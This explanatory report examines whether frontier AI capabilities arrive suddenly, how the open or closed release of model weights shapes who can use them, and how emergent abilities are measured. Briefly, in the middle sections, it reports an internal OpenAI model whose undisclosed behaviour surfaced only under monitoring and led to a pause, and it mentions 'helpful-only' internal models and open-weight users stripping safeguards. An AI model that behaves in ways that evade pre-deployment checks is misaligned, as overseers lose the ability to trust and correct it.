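# Whether frontier AI advances are discontinuous and who controls their diffusion

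## The path of an AI capability from training to general use

A frontier model is an AI model with general capability at or near the highest of its time. In November 2026 the newest included OpenAI's Astra 6.2 and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared on his blog. Leading models converse in many languages, write software and solve graduate-level problems in mathematics and science. Almost a billion people use general-purpose AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

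Researchers and policymakers often ask whether new frontier AI capabilities arrive suddenly or gradually, and who decides which people, firms and states can use a capability once one developer has it. The answers depend on which of a capability's several dates is used.

### Models, weights and benchmarks

A frontier model is a large neural network, made up of layers of simple computing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and training adjusts the weights to improve the network's outputs. The finished weights are stored in a file. Anyone with a copy of that file and enough chips can run the model, while everyone else depends on someone who can.

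Training has two main stages. In the first, pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. A language model learns at this stage by predicting how a text continues. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Pre-training produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is awkward to use.

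In post-training, the developer trains the model further on selected examples, or rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones (reinforcement learning), and alternates this with testing until it is satisfied with the results. Earlier improvements came mostly from making models larger, but since January 2025 a growing share has come from post-training and from giving models more computing time per question. A company can therefore improve a model substantially without repeating the expensive first stage of training. During training, the company saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, which its staff can test like any other model.

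A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models released at different times. Scores can mislead because a model may have been trained on the answers if the questions leaked into its training data, and because success on tidy test problems often overstates how useful a model is in real work. The date a score rises is therefore only a rough guide to when a capability arrived.

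### Seven dates in the life of a capability

A capability that reaches general use has up to seven dates to record: when a trained model first has it, when someone notices it, when the developer's staff use it, when selected outsiders get access, when the public gets access through a service, when the weights of an equivalent model become downloadable, and when people adopt it. Different people can act at each stage.

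The date when a model first gains a capability is the hardest to establish. Suppose a base model solves a certain problem in 2 attempts out of 100. A tester who allows one attempt will almost always record a failure. A tester who allows k attempts and counts any success is measuring pass@k. If the attempts are independent, this equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of success on a single try. With p at 0.02 and k at 100, it is about 87%. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) cites Yue and colleagues (2025), who found that base models can match or beat their own post-trained versions when k is large enough. On those tasks, the base models already had the ability, and post-training made it reliable.

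*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes elicitation, where post-training makes a behaviour already within the model's reach more reliable, from creation, where it extends what the model can reach. A higher score after post-training could come from either. At this stage, only the people running the training can intervene, by choosing the data and rewards and deciding whether to continue the run.

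Once a model has gained a capability, someone has to notice it. Developers test their checkpoints, but they tend to test for the capabilities they expect. Anthropic, for example, did not explicitly train its Mythos Preview model to exploit software flaws, and attributes that skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. When staff learn of a capability, managers can order more tests, add safeguards, warn a government or keep quiet.

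The developer's staff usually use the model next. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, count any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can also buy it. Either definition gives a first day of use, so the difference matters little for dating a capability. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025, updated 2026) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as models that the companies appear to have used themselves before release.

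Staff may also have access to AI systems that the public will never get. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and internal systems with permission to change code or launch training runs. Outsiders get no independent evidence of any of this, so regulators know only what the company reports.

The developer gives selected customers and evaluators access on terms it sets. OpenAI executives told Fortune (2025) that "Alpha customers" had been testing GPT-5.2 for several weeks before its launch. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes OpenAI's November 2026 agreement to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to internal material that can include checkpoints and source code. These outsiders can find faults and, where their agreements allow it, publish them, but the company decides whether to release the model.

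Public access normally means a website, an app or a programming interface through which customers send requests to the developer's computers. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced general availability on 9 July 2026, after a limited preview. A model offered only this way is a closed model. Its developer can watch for misuse, ban users, tighten safeguards or withdraw the model. The public version need not be the developer's strongest. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to keep their largest models back and sell cheaper ones trained on their outputs. Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the matter, half expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public deployment. These are forecasts from a small group, but they are a reason not to assume that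 the best public model is the best in existence.

Releasing a model's weights for download changes who can use a capability more than any other step. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that the developer permanently loses the power to monitor use, control access or withdraw the model. Users can remove safeguards and pass copies on. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that developers must settle these matters before release, because they cannot change their decisions afterwards and can hardly trace the copies. If a rival releases the weights of a model with the same capability, the caution of the company that had it first no longer limits who can use it.

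Adoption, meaning actual use by people and organisations, is up to the users. They may take years over it, or never bother.

Companies have procedures for parts of this path. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides it into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model advances. But the steps from training to general use need not happen in a fixed order. A developer of open-weight models can launch a service and publish the weights at the same time. Goodfire's researchers are to examine OpenAI's models during training runs, possibly before most OpenAI staff have used them. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic published detailed benchmark results for its Mythos model before releasing it, so the public knew of abilities it could not yet use. A thief who copied the weights could skip most of the steps. Models can also return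 to an earlier step or stop advancing. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

### Two meanings of "discovery"

"Discovery" is ambiguous here. It can mean a developer finding out what its model can do, or people using a model to find out something about the world, such as a proof or an unknown flaw in a program. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that helps security researchers look for unknown flaws, is a tool for the second kind of discovery.

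*OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI staff had set an internal model to work for long periods on loosely defined problems, some of them mathematical. OpenAI credits the mathematical work with a new result, the disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. After staff had begun using the model, monitoring revealed behaviour that the company's tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused the model and later restored limited access.

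A proof spreads differently from the AI capability that helped produce it. Anyone can read the proof once it is published, but only people who can run the model can use that capability to produce another.

### The same advance from inside and outside

A hypothetical example shows how much the date of observation matters. A company tests its models on 100 software repair tasks but publishes scores only when it releases a model, and no other developer does better in the meantime.

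| Date | Event | Best score inside the company | Best score known to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2030 | The company releases Model A | 30 | 30 |
| 1 March 2030 | Pre-training of Model B ends | 38 | 30 |
| 15 April 2030 | After a round of post-training, an engineer notices that Model B can repair faults spread over several files | 47 | 30 |
| 1 June 2030 | Staff begin to use an improved Model B | 55 | 30 |
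| 1 August 2030 | Twenty customers receive a test version | 64 | 30 |
| 20 September 2030 | The company releases Model B through its service | 70 | 70 |
| 5 March 2031 | Another developer publishes weights that score 70; the company is testing Model C | 81 | 70 |

For the public, the best score stays flat for eight months and then rises by 40 points in a day. The company's staff see it rise in five steps of at most nine points each. The twenty customers see two steps, a large one in August and a small one in September.

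Real launches partly fit this pattern. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-5.5 a "new class of intelligence" and also, The Decoder reports, the culmination of a two-year research effort. An OpenAI executive told Fortune that the company had been building GPT-5.2 "for many months". Kwon and Casper explain the pattern by noting that customers want stable versions and scheduled releases, while a company can alter its internal systems continuously. But neither a long project nor continuous alteration proves that ability rose smoothly, because a team can work for two years and get most of its improvement in the last month.

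Outsiders rarely have the intermediate measurements they would need to tell whether a capability appeared suddenly or developed gradually. One possible measurement is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model gave to each successive piece of text, so a perplexity of 10 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. Lower is better, and perplexity can show small improvements even when no benchmark answer changes from wrong to right. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time as a contribution to a common measure of progress. But the figures come from the company's internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist,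 Jakub Pachocki, concedes that values are hard to compare between laboratories and that perplexity does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, which has been a large source of recent improvement.

Even a full internal record would not settle whether Model B is a discontinuity, meaning a single advance well above the extrapolated past trend. That depends on how fast scores were rising before Model A, and the table does not go back that far. A gain of forty points in eight months might be ordinary progress released all at once, or several years' worth of progress.

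### Why the two questions belong together

Even if Model B was far above trend, what the company could do with that position would depend on what others did. The rival's open weights came five and a half months after the public release, and almost eleven months after the engineer noticed the new repair ability in April. The replication lag is the time between one developer first reaching a capability and another developer, or the best open-weight model, matching it. The first developer has a head start while only it and the users it approves can use the capability, and its decisions about access have their greatest effect during that time.

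AISI measured a gap of this kind for cyberattack skills. Two open-weight models from 2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap was six to ten months. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair their systems before others get similar tools without the safeguards. Because AISI compared release dates, the figures exclude the time each developer had its model before release. The gap also may not hold for newer models, since AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026 and does not claim that open-weight models will match them as quickly as before.

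A larger advance does not always give a developer a longer head start. If a developer is twelve months ahead of trend but rivals catch up in two months, it controls access to the capability for only those two months. An advance that is exactly on trend gives its developer two years of control if rivals take that long to match it.

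## What counts as a discontinuity, and how common they have been

Saying that a developer is twelve months ahead of trend requires choosing a measure, working out how fast it had been rising and comparing the new result with that rate. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, did this for dozens of older technologies to learn how often progress jumps. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures a discontinuity by how many years ahead of the past trend the progress came.

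### Turning a jump into years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the calculation:

1. Choose a metric and collect its record values and their dates. The researchers avoided metrics that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.
2. Decide the shape of the past trend. They assumed either a straight line or exponential growth, which means a constant percentage each year, unless the data very clearly followed another curve.
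3. Work out the past rate, as the average progress between the first and last points of the period chosen.
4. Divide the new advance by that rate, to convert it into years of past progress.
5. Subtract the years that actually passed since the previous record.

For a straight-line trend, the discontinuity is (new record − old record) ÷ yearly rate − years elapsed. For an exponential trend, it is ln(new record ÷ old record) ÷ g − years elapsed, where g is the yearly growth rate on a logarithmic scale.

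In AI Impacts' example, the record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new development reaches 800. At the old rate, those 200 units would have taken 100 years. They took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity "substantial" if it represents at least ten years of progress and "large" if it represents at least a hundred, so this one is substantial and falls just short of large. A discontinuity is also "robust" if a researcher judges that the past trend was clear and the new point falls well outside any plausible continuation of it. Robustness matters because some data are sparse. The data on book production in Western Europe contain four jumps of more than a century, but the points are fifty or a hundred years apart, so an ordinary fluctuation can look like a century of progress.

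### Jumps, fast progress, acceleration and catch-up

Four different histories can follow a record of 600 units:

| History | Past rate per year | New record | Calculation | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 2 | 800 after 5 years | 200 ÷ 2 − 5 | 95 |
| Fast, steady progress | 40 | 800 after 5 years | 200 ÷ 40 − 5 | 0 |
| Acceleration | 2 | 606 after 1 year, then 6 more every year | 6 ÷ 2 − 1 | About 2 for each early advance |
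| Catch-up | 2, then a standstill | 800 after 100 years | 200 ÷ 2 − 100 | 0 |

A gain of 200 units in five years can therefore be a huge discontinuity or none at all, depending on the metric's history. Fast progress can transform an industry while staying on trend. A metric that doubles every year gains as much in the latest year as in all the years before it, and anyone who had fitted an exponential curve to the earlier data would have expected that.

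After a jump, progress returns to the old rate of 2 units a year, so 800 is followed by 802 and 804, and the lead over the old trend stays at 95 years. If progress accelerates instead, the lead keeps growing. After five years at 6 units a year, the record is 630, which is ten years ahead of the old trend, although no single year added more than about two years to the lead. Land speed records came close to this pattern. Around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, the rate of improvement rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year, but no record was ten years ahead of the straight line through all the earlier ones.

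Jumps and accelerations are easy to confuse when measurements are rare. If nobody checks the accelerating metric until the fifth year, the calculation becomes 30 ÷ 2 − 5, or ten years, and the same smooth history counts as a substantial discontinuity. Outsiders who see an AI developer's progress only at each release have this problem. AI Impacts starts a new, faster trend only after two unusually large advances in a row, so it will also count the start of some accelerations as jumps.

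Jumps and accelerations also occur together. Grace (2020), one of the investigation's authors, found a fairly sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. In 1987, for example, a new ceramic raised the highest known temperature for superconductivity (conducting electricity without resistance) by 140 years' worth of progress. The record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41. Grace calls the association a quick observation that needs checking, but it is a reason to watch what follows a jump before classifying it.

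Progress that only makes up for a period of stagnation scores zero, because the stagnant years count as elapsed time. AI Impacts identifies one such plateau in the record for structure height, which began with a television mast in 1963 and ended with the Burj Khalifa in Dubai in 2009. The Burj Khalifa was about 30 years ahead of trend among freestanding structures, but AI Impacts lists no substantial discontinuity for it among structures of all kinds, where the 46-year wait lowers its score.

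### Ten large jumps, and many smaller ones

AI Impacts studied 38 trends in 21 areas. It found ten events that each produced a robust discontinuity of more than a century in at least one metric, and 53 events that produced smaller or less robust ones. The ten were the Pyramid of Djoser in about 2650 BC, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, a German long-range gun of the First World War, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental ballistic missile and the 1987 superconductor. Eighteen of the 38 trends had no substantial discontinuity, and some celebrated inventions had little effect on the metrics. For example, penicillin did not put the decline in American syphilis deaths even ten years ahead of trend.

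The Great Eastern, Isambard Kingdom Brunel's iron ship of 1858, had about six times the volume of any other ship afloat. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) uses the Royal Navy's largest warships as a stand-in for ships in general, for which the researchers had no long record. That seems reasonable, since three years before the Great Eastern the largest ship of any kind was only slightly bigger than the largest warships. The Great Eastern measured 22,990 tons by an old formula for cargo capacity, while the navy's record, set in 1852, was 3,759. On an exponential trend this put the ship 416 years ahead, which implies that warship capacity had been growing by less than half a percent a year.

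The figure depends heavily on the curve. Warship sizes also fit a hyperbola, which rises ever more steeply and reaches infinity at a fixed date, here about 1869. On that trend, a ship of any size was due within eleven years, so the Great Eastern was eleven years early, the most any ship launched then could have been. The figure also depends on the metric. Nuño Sempere measured the ship by its length in *Discontinuous Progress* and put it about 40 years ahead.

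Ship size did not grow any faster after the Great Eastern. The ship lost money, and nobody built a longer one for 41 years. AI Impacts attributes the Great Eastern's size to some combination of technical innovation and poor financial decisions.

Nuclear weapons were a far larger jump. Explosives are usually compared by how much TNT it takes to match one kilogram of each. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had improved from roughly half a kilogram of TNT to two. The first nuclear weapons reached around 4,500 kilograms. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier pace, and still more than 3,000 years if the trend is treated as a straight line or leaves out early gunpowder.

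Nuclear weapons brought thousands of years' worth of progress in destruction per aircraft, but there may have been no advance in destruction per dollar. In 2014 dollars, an additional bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, and the average was $111,000 including development costs. TNT had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The comparison is rough because the TNT price covers only the explosive, while the nuclear figure covers the whole weapon.

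Particle accelerators became vastly more powerful without a jump large enough to count as a discontinuity. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2019) examined the energy of the particles, the energy available when they collide, and the Lorentz factor, which measures how strongly the effects of relativity apply to them. It used a single exponential curve for each metric over the whole series and found no machine more than ten years ahead of the trend on any of them.

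### Why these counts are not a frequency

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one large, robust discontinuity. That percentage does not generalize to all technologies, because AI Impacts went looking for jumps. It asked the public for suggestions, offered a bounty for good ones and searched image results for abrupt graphs. If only 12 of 1,000 trends in the world had such a jump, and the search found all 12 along with 26 others, AI Impacts would still report 32%, although the true share would be 1.2%.

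AI Impacts therefore treats its counts as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. The bound is uncertain because the researchers examined some trends only over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them. The findings still show that jumps equal to a century or more of progress happen, in metrics as different as bridge length and message speed.

AI Impacts wanted the history to serve as a prior, an estimate of how likely something is before considering evidence specific to the case. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* starts with the chance of a large jump in any given technology, which it describes as quite low, and then examines whether artificial general intelligence might be different.

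In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere tried to avoid selection bias when estimating how common discontinuities are. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had presumably not been thinking about discontinuities. After briefly researching each, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the discontinuities "big", or 24% of the list. He guessed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' test for large and robust discontinuities, leaving 4 in 50, which he rounded up to about 10%. For technologies that have a big discontinuity, he estimated the chance of it occurring in a given year at about 1%, based on an average wait of 88 years from 1750 or from the technology's beginning, whichever came later.

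This sample is much less skewed, but the classifications are one person's quick judgements. Sempere suspected that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many. A commenter who had worked on the AI Impacts investigation pointed out that the two lists shared eight technologies. Sempere had marked seven of them as plausibly having big discontinuities, while AI Impacts had found discontinuities in three. The commenter also asked what should count as one technology, since a broad entry like "robotics" covers many more devices than a narrow one like "condoms" and so probably contains a jump somewhere. Sempere split his list into broad and narrow entries and found big discontinuities in 24% of each group, though medium-sized ones were more common among the broad entries.

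For AI, Sempere raised his estimate to a 30% chance of a large, robust discontinuity, but admitted that he had no principled way to make the adjustment. The history supports the claim that such jumps are uncommon but real, though it is not enough to derive a precise probability for AI.

Another commenter doubted that the question was useful. He argued that almost any development looks continuous to someone with enough archives and hindsight, and that it matters more whether the development surprises the people who have to respond. Shipbuilders may have watched large ships improve year by year, but the ships could still shock people in Tokugawa Japan, who had taken no part in that progress. Distance from trend does not measure this kind of surprise, because a steady trend can surprise people who were not following it or leave them too little time to prepare.

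### What happens when the trend is only a few years old

When progress is slow, even a small advance can pass a threshold measured in years of progress. In 1859 the warship Victoria exceeded the navy's previous tonnage record by less than a tenth, and AI Impacts counts that as a discontinuity of 12 years.

AI progresses so much faster that a ten-year discontinuity is almost out of reach. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 benchmarks into a single scale that gives each model one capability score. The research organisation Epoch AI uses a rescaled version for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On the original scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 scores 1.60 and its GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the best score had been rising by about 0.55 a year. A ten-year discontinuity would need a single advance of at least 5.5 units, more than five times the difference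 between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Even extraordinary spending might not produce an advance large enough to count as a discontinuity. In the discussion of Sempere's prior, a commenter imagined a secret American project that spent about $1 trillion when the largest known AI projects cost about $100 million. At the rate computing power for the largest AI systems had been growing, this ten-thousandfold increase would have put the project slightly less than four years ahead of trend. A threshold that excludes such a project is of little use for judging frontier models.

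The choice of metric can also change whether an advance counts as a discontinuity. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as the largest earlier language model, which Microsoft had introduced a few months before. That looks like a jump in size. Several participants in the same discussion thought GPT-3 had continued the existing trend in perplexity. Another replied that a jump in reasoning or code-writing would matter even if there were none in perplexity. That is true, but anyone who checks enough metrics will eventually find one that jumps by chance, so the metric has to be chosen before the result is known.

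The size of a discontinuity also depends on the scale used to measure progress. AlexNet, a neural network, won a 2012 competition for labelling images with an error rate of 16.4%, when every entry in the two previous years had got at least 25% wrong. With so little history, the shape of the trend was unclear. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet three years ahead of the trend by the plain error rate, four by the logarithm of the error rate and six by its reciprocal (one divided by the rate). There is a case for the last two scales, because cutting errors from 50% to 49% is easier than cutting them from 2% to 1%.

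Another common measure is a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take humans. Suppose the best horizon in successive years is 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, and a model released the next year reaches 16. On a logarithmic scale, this doubling is exactly on trend. On a linear scale, the past rate averages about 2.3 hours a year, so the 8-hour gain represents 3.4 years of progress and puts the model 2.4 years ahead of trend. Ho and colleagues found that equal steps on their capability scale multiply the time horizon by a roughly constant factor, about 7.6 for each year of progress. Steady progress on their scale can therefore appear as a steep curve when the same models are plotted by time horizon.

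Analysts also disagree about the shape of the curve. METR, which evaluates AI models, fitted an exponential to its time-horizon data. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits S-shaped curves to the same data and predicts a plateau in the near future unless another breakthrough arrives. A model that landed exactly on METR's curve could lie above that plateau. The S-shaped trend would never reach the model's score, so the model's lead in years would be infinite. Using a different curve had the opposite effect for the Great Eastern, shrinking the ship's lead from four centuries to eleven years.

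The baseline's start date can matter as much. Suppose a score rises by 5 points a year for three years and by 15 a year for the next three, and then a new model adds 15 points in a year. The model is six months ahead of the six-year average of 10 points a year, exactly on the trend of the last three years, and two years ahead of the trend of the first three. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose that anyone testing whether AI progress has sped up should first quantify progress, then determine a baseline trend, and only then judge whether a model breaks it. That order helps only if nobody adjusts the baseline after seeing the model's score.

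### Months ahead of trend, and normal scatter

For frontier models, AI Impacts' calculation works better in months and without a ten-year threshold. Months ahead of trend are the months the previous trend would have taken to reach a model's score, minus the months that actually passed. A negative number means the model was behind trend.

The hypothetical Model B raised the public record from 30 to 70 in about eight months. If scores had been rising by 20 points a year, those 40 points would have taken 24 months, so Model B is about 16 months ahead of trend. If they had been rising by 60 points a year, Model B is on trend. Measuring an advance in months also makes it easy to compare with the time rivals take to match it.

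The answer is only as reliable as the estimated rate. Ho and colleagues estimate 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Suppose a model raises the record by 0.55 units in six months. It is six months ahead by the central estimate, but about nine months ahead at the low end of the interval and about four at the high end. With this much uncertainty, a claim that one model is two months further ahead than another means little.

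The number of months a result is ahead of the trend is also not enough to tell whether it is unusual. Suppose record scores on two benchmarks both rise by 10 points a year, but records normally fall within about 1 point of the trend line on the first and miss it by about 6 on the second. A model 5 points above the line is six months ahead on both. That gap is five times the normal scatter on the first benchmark and needs an explanation, but it is ordinary on the second.

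This comparison measures what AI Impacts' researchers judged by eye when they called a discontinuity robust. It equals (actual score − score predicted by the trend) ÷ normal scatter, where normal scatter is the standard deviation of earlier scores around the trend line. An advance that is many months ahead of the trend and above it by several times the normal scatter is a good candidate for a discontinuity. With only five or six earlier records, though, the scatter is a rough estimate.

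*TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems' taste in research experiments with that of human experts. One of its measures, plotted against models' ECI scores, appeared to change trend at GPT-5.2. To test whether chance could explain this, the researchers fitted a single line through all the frontier models and used their scatter around it to generate 3,000 artificial series with no real change of trend. About 3 in 1,000 such series would show a break as sharp as the real one. This is evidence of a lasting change in the trend, not of a one-time jump.

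Chess programs show why a small jump can deserve attention. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no ten-year discontinuity in the best program's rating between 1984 and 2018. But progress had been so regular that a 2008 jump equal to four years of progress at the previous rate stood out. Part of it came from better software. The rest seems to have occurred because the Swedish association that compiled the ratings had started testing some of the programs on faster computers.

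## How gradual gains can look like sudden jumps

Part of the 2008 jump in chess ratings seems to have come from the testers' faster computers. Since 2022, researchers have had a similar argument about how much of a sudden improvement in a language model comes from the model itself and how much comes from the way people measure it.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Performance stays close to random guessing up to a certain model size, then rises well above that level. In tests of short arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored near zero until it had 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA until it had 68 billion. Some techniques also had thresholds. For example, having a model write out its intermediate steps helped only from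 about 100 billion parameters.

A language model's failure at a task has turned out to be weak evidence that a larger model will fail too. Given a single example, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later did better than chance without the redesign they had suggested.

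The horizontal axis of these charts shows model size or training computation, not time. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, models go from guessing to clear success over a thirty- to fiftyfold increase in computation, which developers could make in many small steps. Wei and colleagues also expected better training data to allow abilities to appear in smaller models. An ability that emerges abruptly with scale therefore need not appear suddenly over time.

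"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" includes the main objection to its own finding that some abilities appear suddenly as models grow. If a scorer gives no credit for partly correct answers, steady improvement may not show in the score until the whole answer is right. On six tasks, models assigned increasing probability to the correct answers while their scores stayed near chance. But the paper calls this an incomplete explanation at best, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests, where there are no partly correct answers to credit.

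*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributes apparent jumps mainly to how answers are scored. A model's loss measures how low a probability the model assigns to the correct next token (a short piece of text, such as a digit), and it tends to fall smoothly as models grow. The chance of getting one token right is e^(−loss), so the chance of getting all L tokens of an answer right is roughly e^(−L × loss). If only fully correct answers count, a smooth fall in loss produces a score that stays near zero and then climbs steeply, especially for long answers.

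Multiple-choice scoring can also make a gradual gain look sudden. A model earns the point only if it gives the right option the highest probability, so on a question with two options, a rise in that probability from 49% to 51% changes the score from zero to full marks.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the same outputs showed smooth improvement. When they added test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries will usually get no answers right on a hundred-question test. They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92% of its claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple choice. That share is informative because BIG-Bench often scores the same task with several metrics.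 Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric.

### When every step must succeed

The same arithmetic applies to tasks with several steps. If all k steps must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing the task is p^k.

| Success rate per step | 10-step task | 20-step task |
|---|---|---|
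| 80% | 11% | 1% |
| 85% | 20% | 4% |
| 90% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% |

Suppose the success rate on each step rises by 3 points a year, from 80% to 95% in five years. Success on the 20-step task then goes from about 1% to 2%, 5%, 10%, 19% and 36%. The last year adds 17 points, compared with an average of 4.4 in the earlier years. The final model is therefore almost three years ahead of a straight-line trend, even though the underlying skill improved at the same pace throughout, but about a month behind an exponential one.

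The steps of a real task rarely fail independently. A model that misinterprets its instructions may fail every step, while one that interprets them correctly may complete them all, so the success rate on long tasks can be higher than p^k implies. A model that detects and corrects its own mistakes will also succeed more often than the formula predicts.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites an example from Ganguli and colleagues (2022), in which models with 6 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters got 1%, 8% and 80% of three-digit addition problems right. If each answer has four digits and the errors are independent, those scores correspond to about 32%, 53% and 95% accuracy per digit. Per-digit accuracy rose by about 19 percentage points per doubling in model size between the two smaller models, but by only about 11 between the two larger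 ones, while the gain in whole-answer accuracy grew from about 6 points per doubling to about 19.

### Jumps that survive a smoother metric

Berti and colleagues doubt that counting wrong tokens is a good measure of arithmetic. A model that answers 2724 when the sum is 9724 gets only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. They also point out that some tasks, including French-to-English translation, showed sharp gains in Wei and colleagues' data even when answers could earn partial credit.

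Better evidence comes from experiments that used continuous measures from the start. Du and colleagues (2024), whose work Berti and colleagues summarise, tested three models repeatedly during training. On several exams, the models scored near chance until their loss fell below a certain value, then improved abruptly. The pattern persisted on the two exams that the researchers also scored by the probability the models assigned to the right answer. Gu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies. When biographies made up less than a critical share of the text, the models memorised almost none of the facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times. The transition also appeared in the loss on fresh test data. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length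 and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time.

All-or-nothing scoring cannot easily explain these results. They show that abrupt learning happens, but because they come from small models or controlled training mixtures, they do not show how often it produces a jump in frontier models.

Chance in training can also make gradual gains look sudden. Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained 200 to 250 small models at each size, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights. Near the size where an ability appeared, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned the task and one that had not. The share that had learned it rose smoothly with size. A researcher who trains one model per size may therefore see a sudden jump or a gradual gain depending on luck, and frontier developers can rarely afford to repeat their largest runs.

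Sun and Wang (2025) looked at more than 5,700 open models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them. This is strong evidence against the idea that all models gain an ability at the same size. It is weaker evidence against jumps within individual model families, because a curve combining all the families would rise gradually if each one jumped at a different size.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhilin Zhao, 2026) describes a simple model in which a network learns many separate skills, starting with the most common. The network learns each skill abruptly, but its overall loss falls smoothly because no single skill contributes much to it. Loss can therefore fall smoothly even when a network suddenly gains a skill people care about.

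### The threshold theorem and its small test

*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2026) proves a general version of the scoring argument. Even when an underlying probability rises in arbitrarily small steps, a pass mark can turn one of those steps into a jump from 0 to 1. In the paper's numerical example, the probability at scale n is 1 − 1/n and the pass mark is 90%. Between scales 9 and 10, the probability rises by about one percentage point and the result changes from fail to pass.

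If an answer has k parts that must all be right, and errors shrink in proportion to scale^(−α), the scale at which the paper's bound guarantees a pass is k^(1/α) times the scale for a one-part answer. When α is 0.5, halving the error rate takes four times the scale, and going from one required part to ten raises the guaranteed passing scale a hundredfold.

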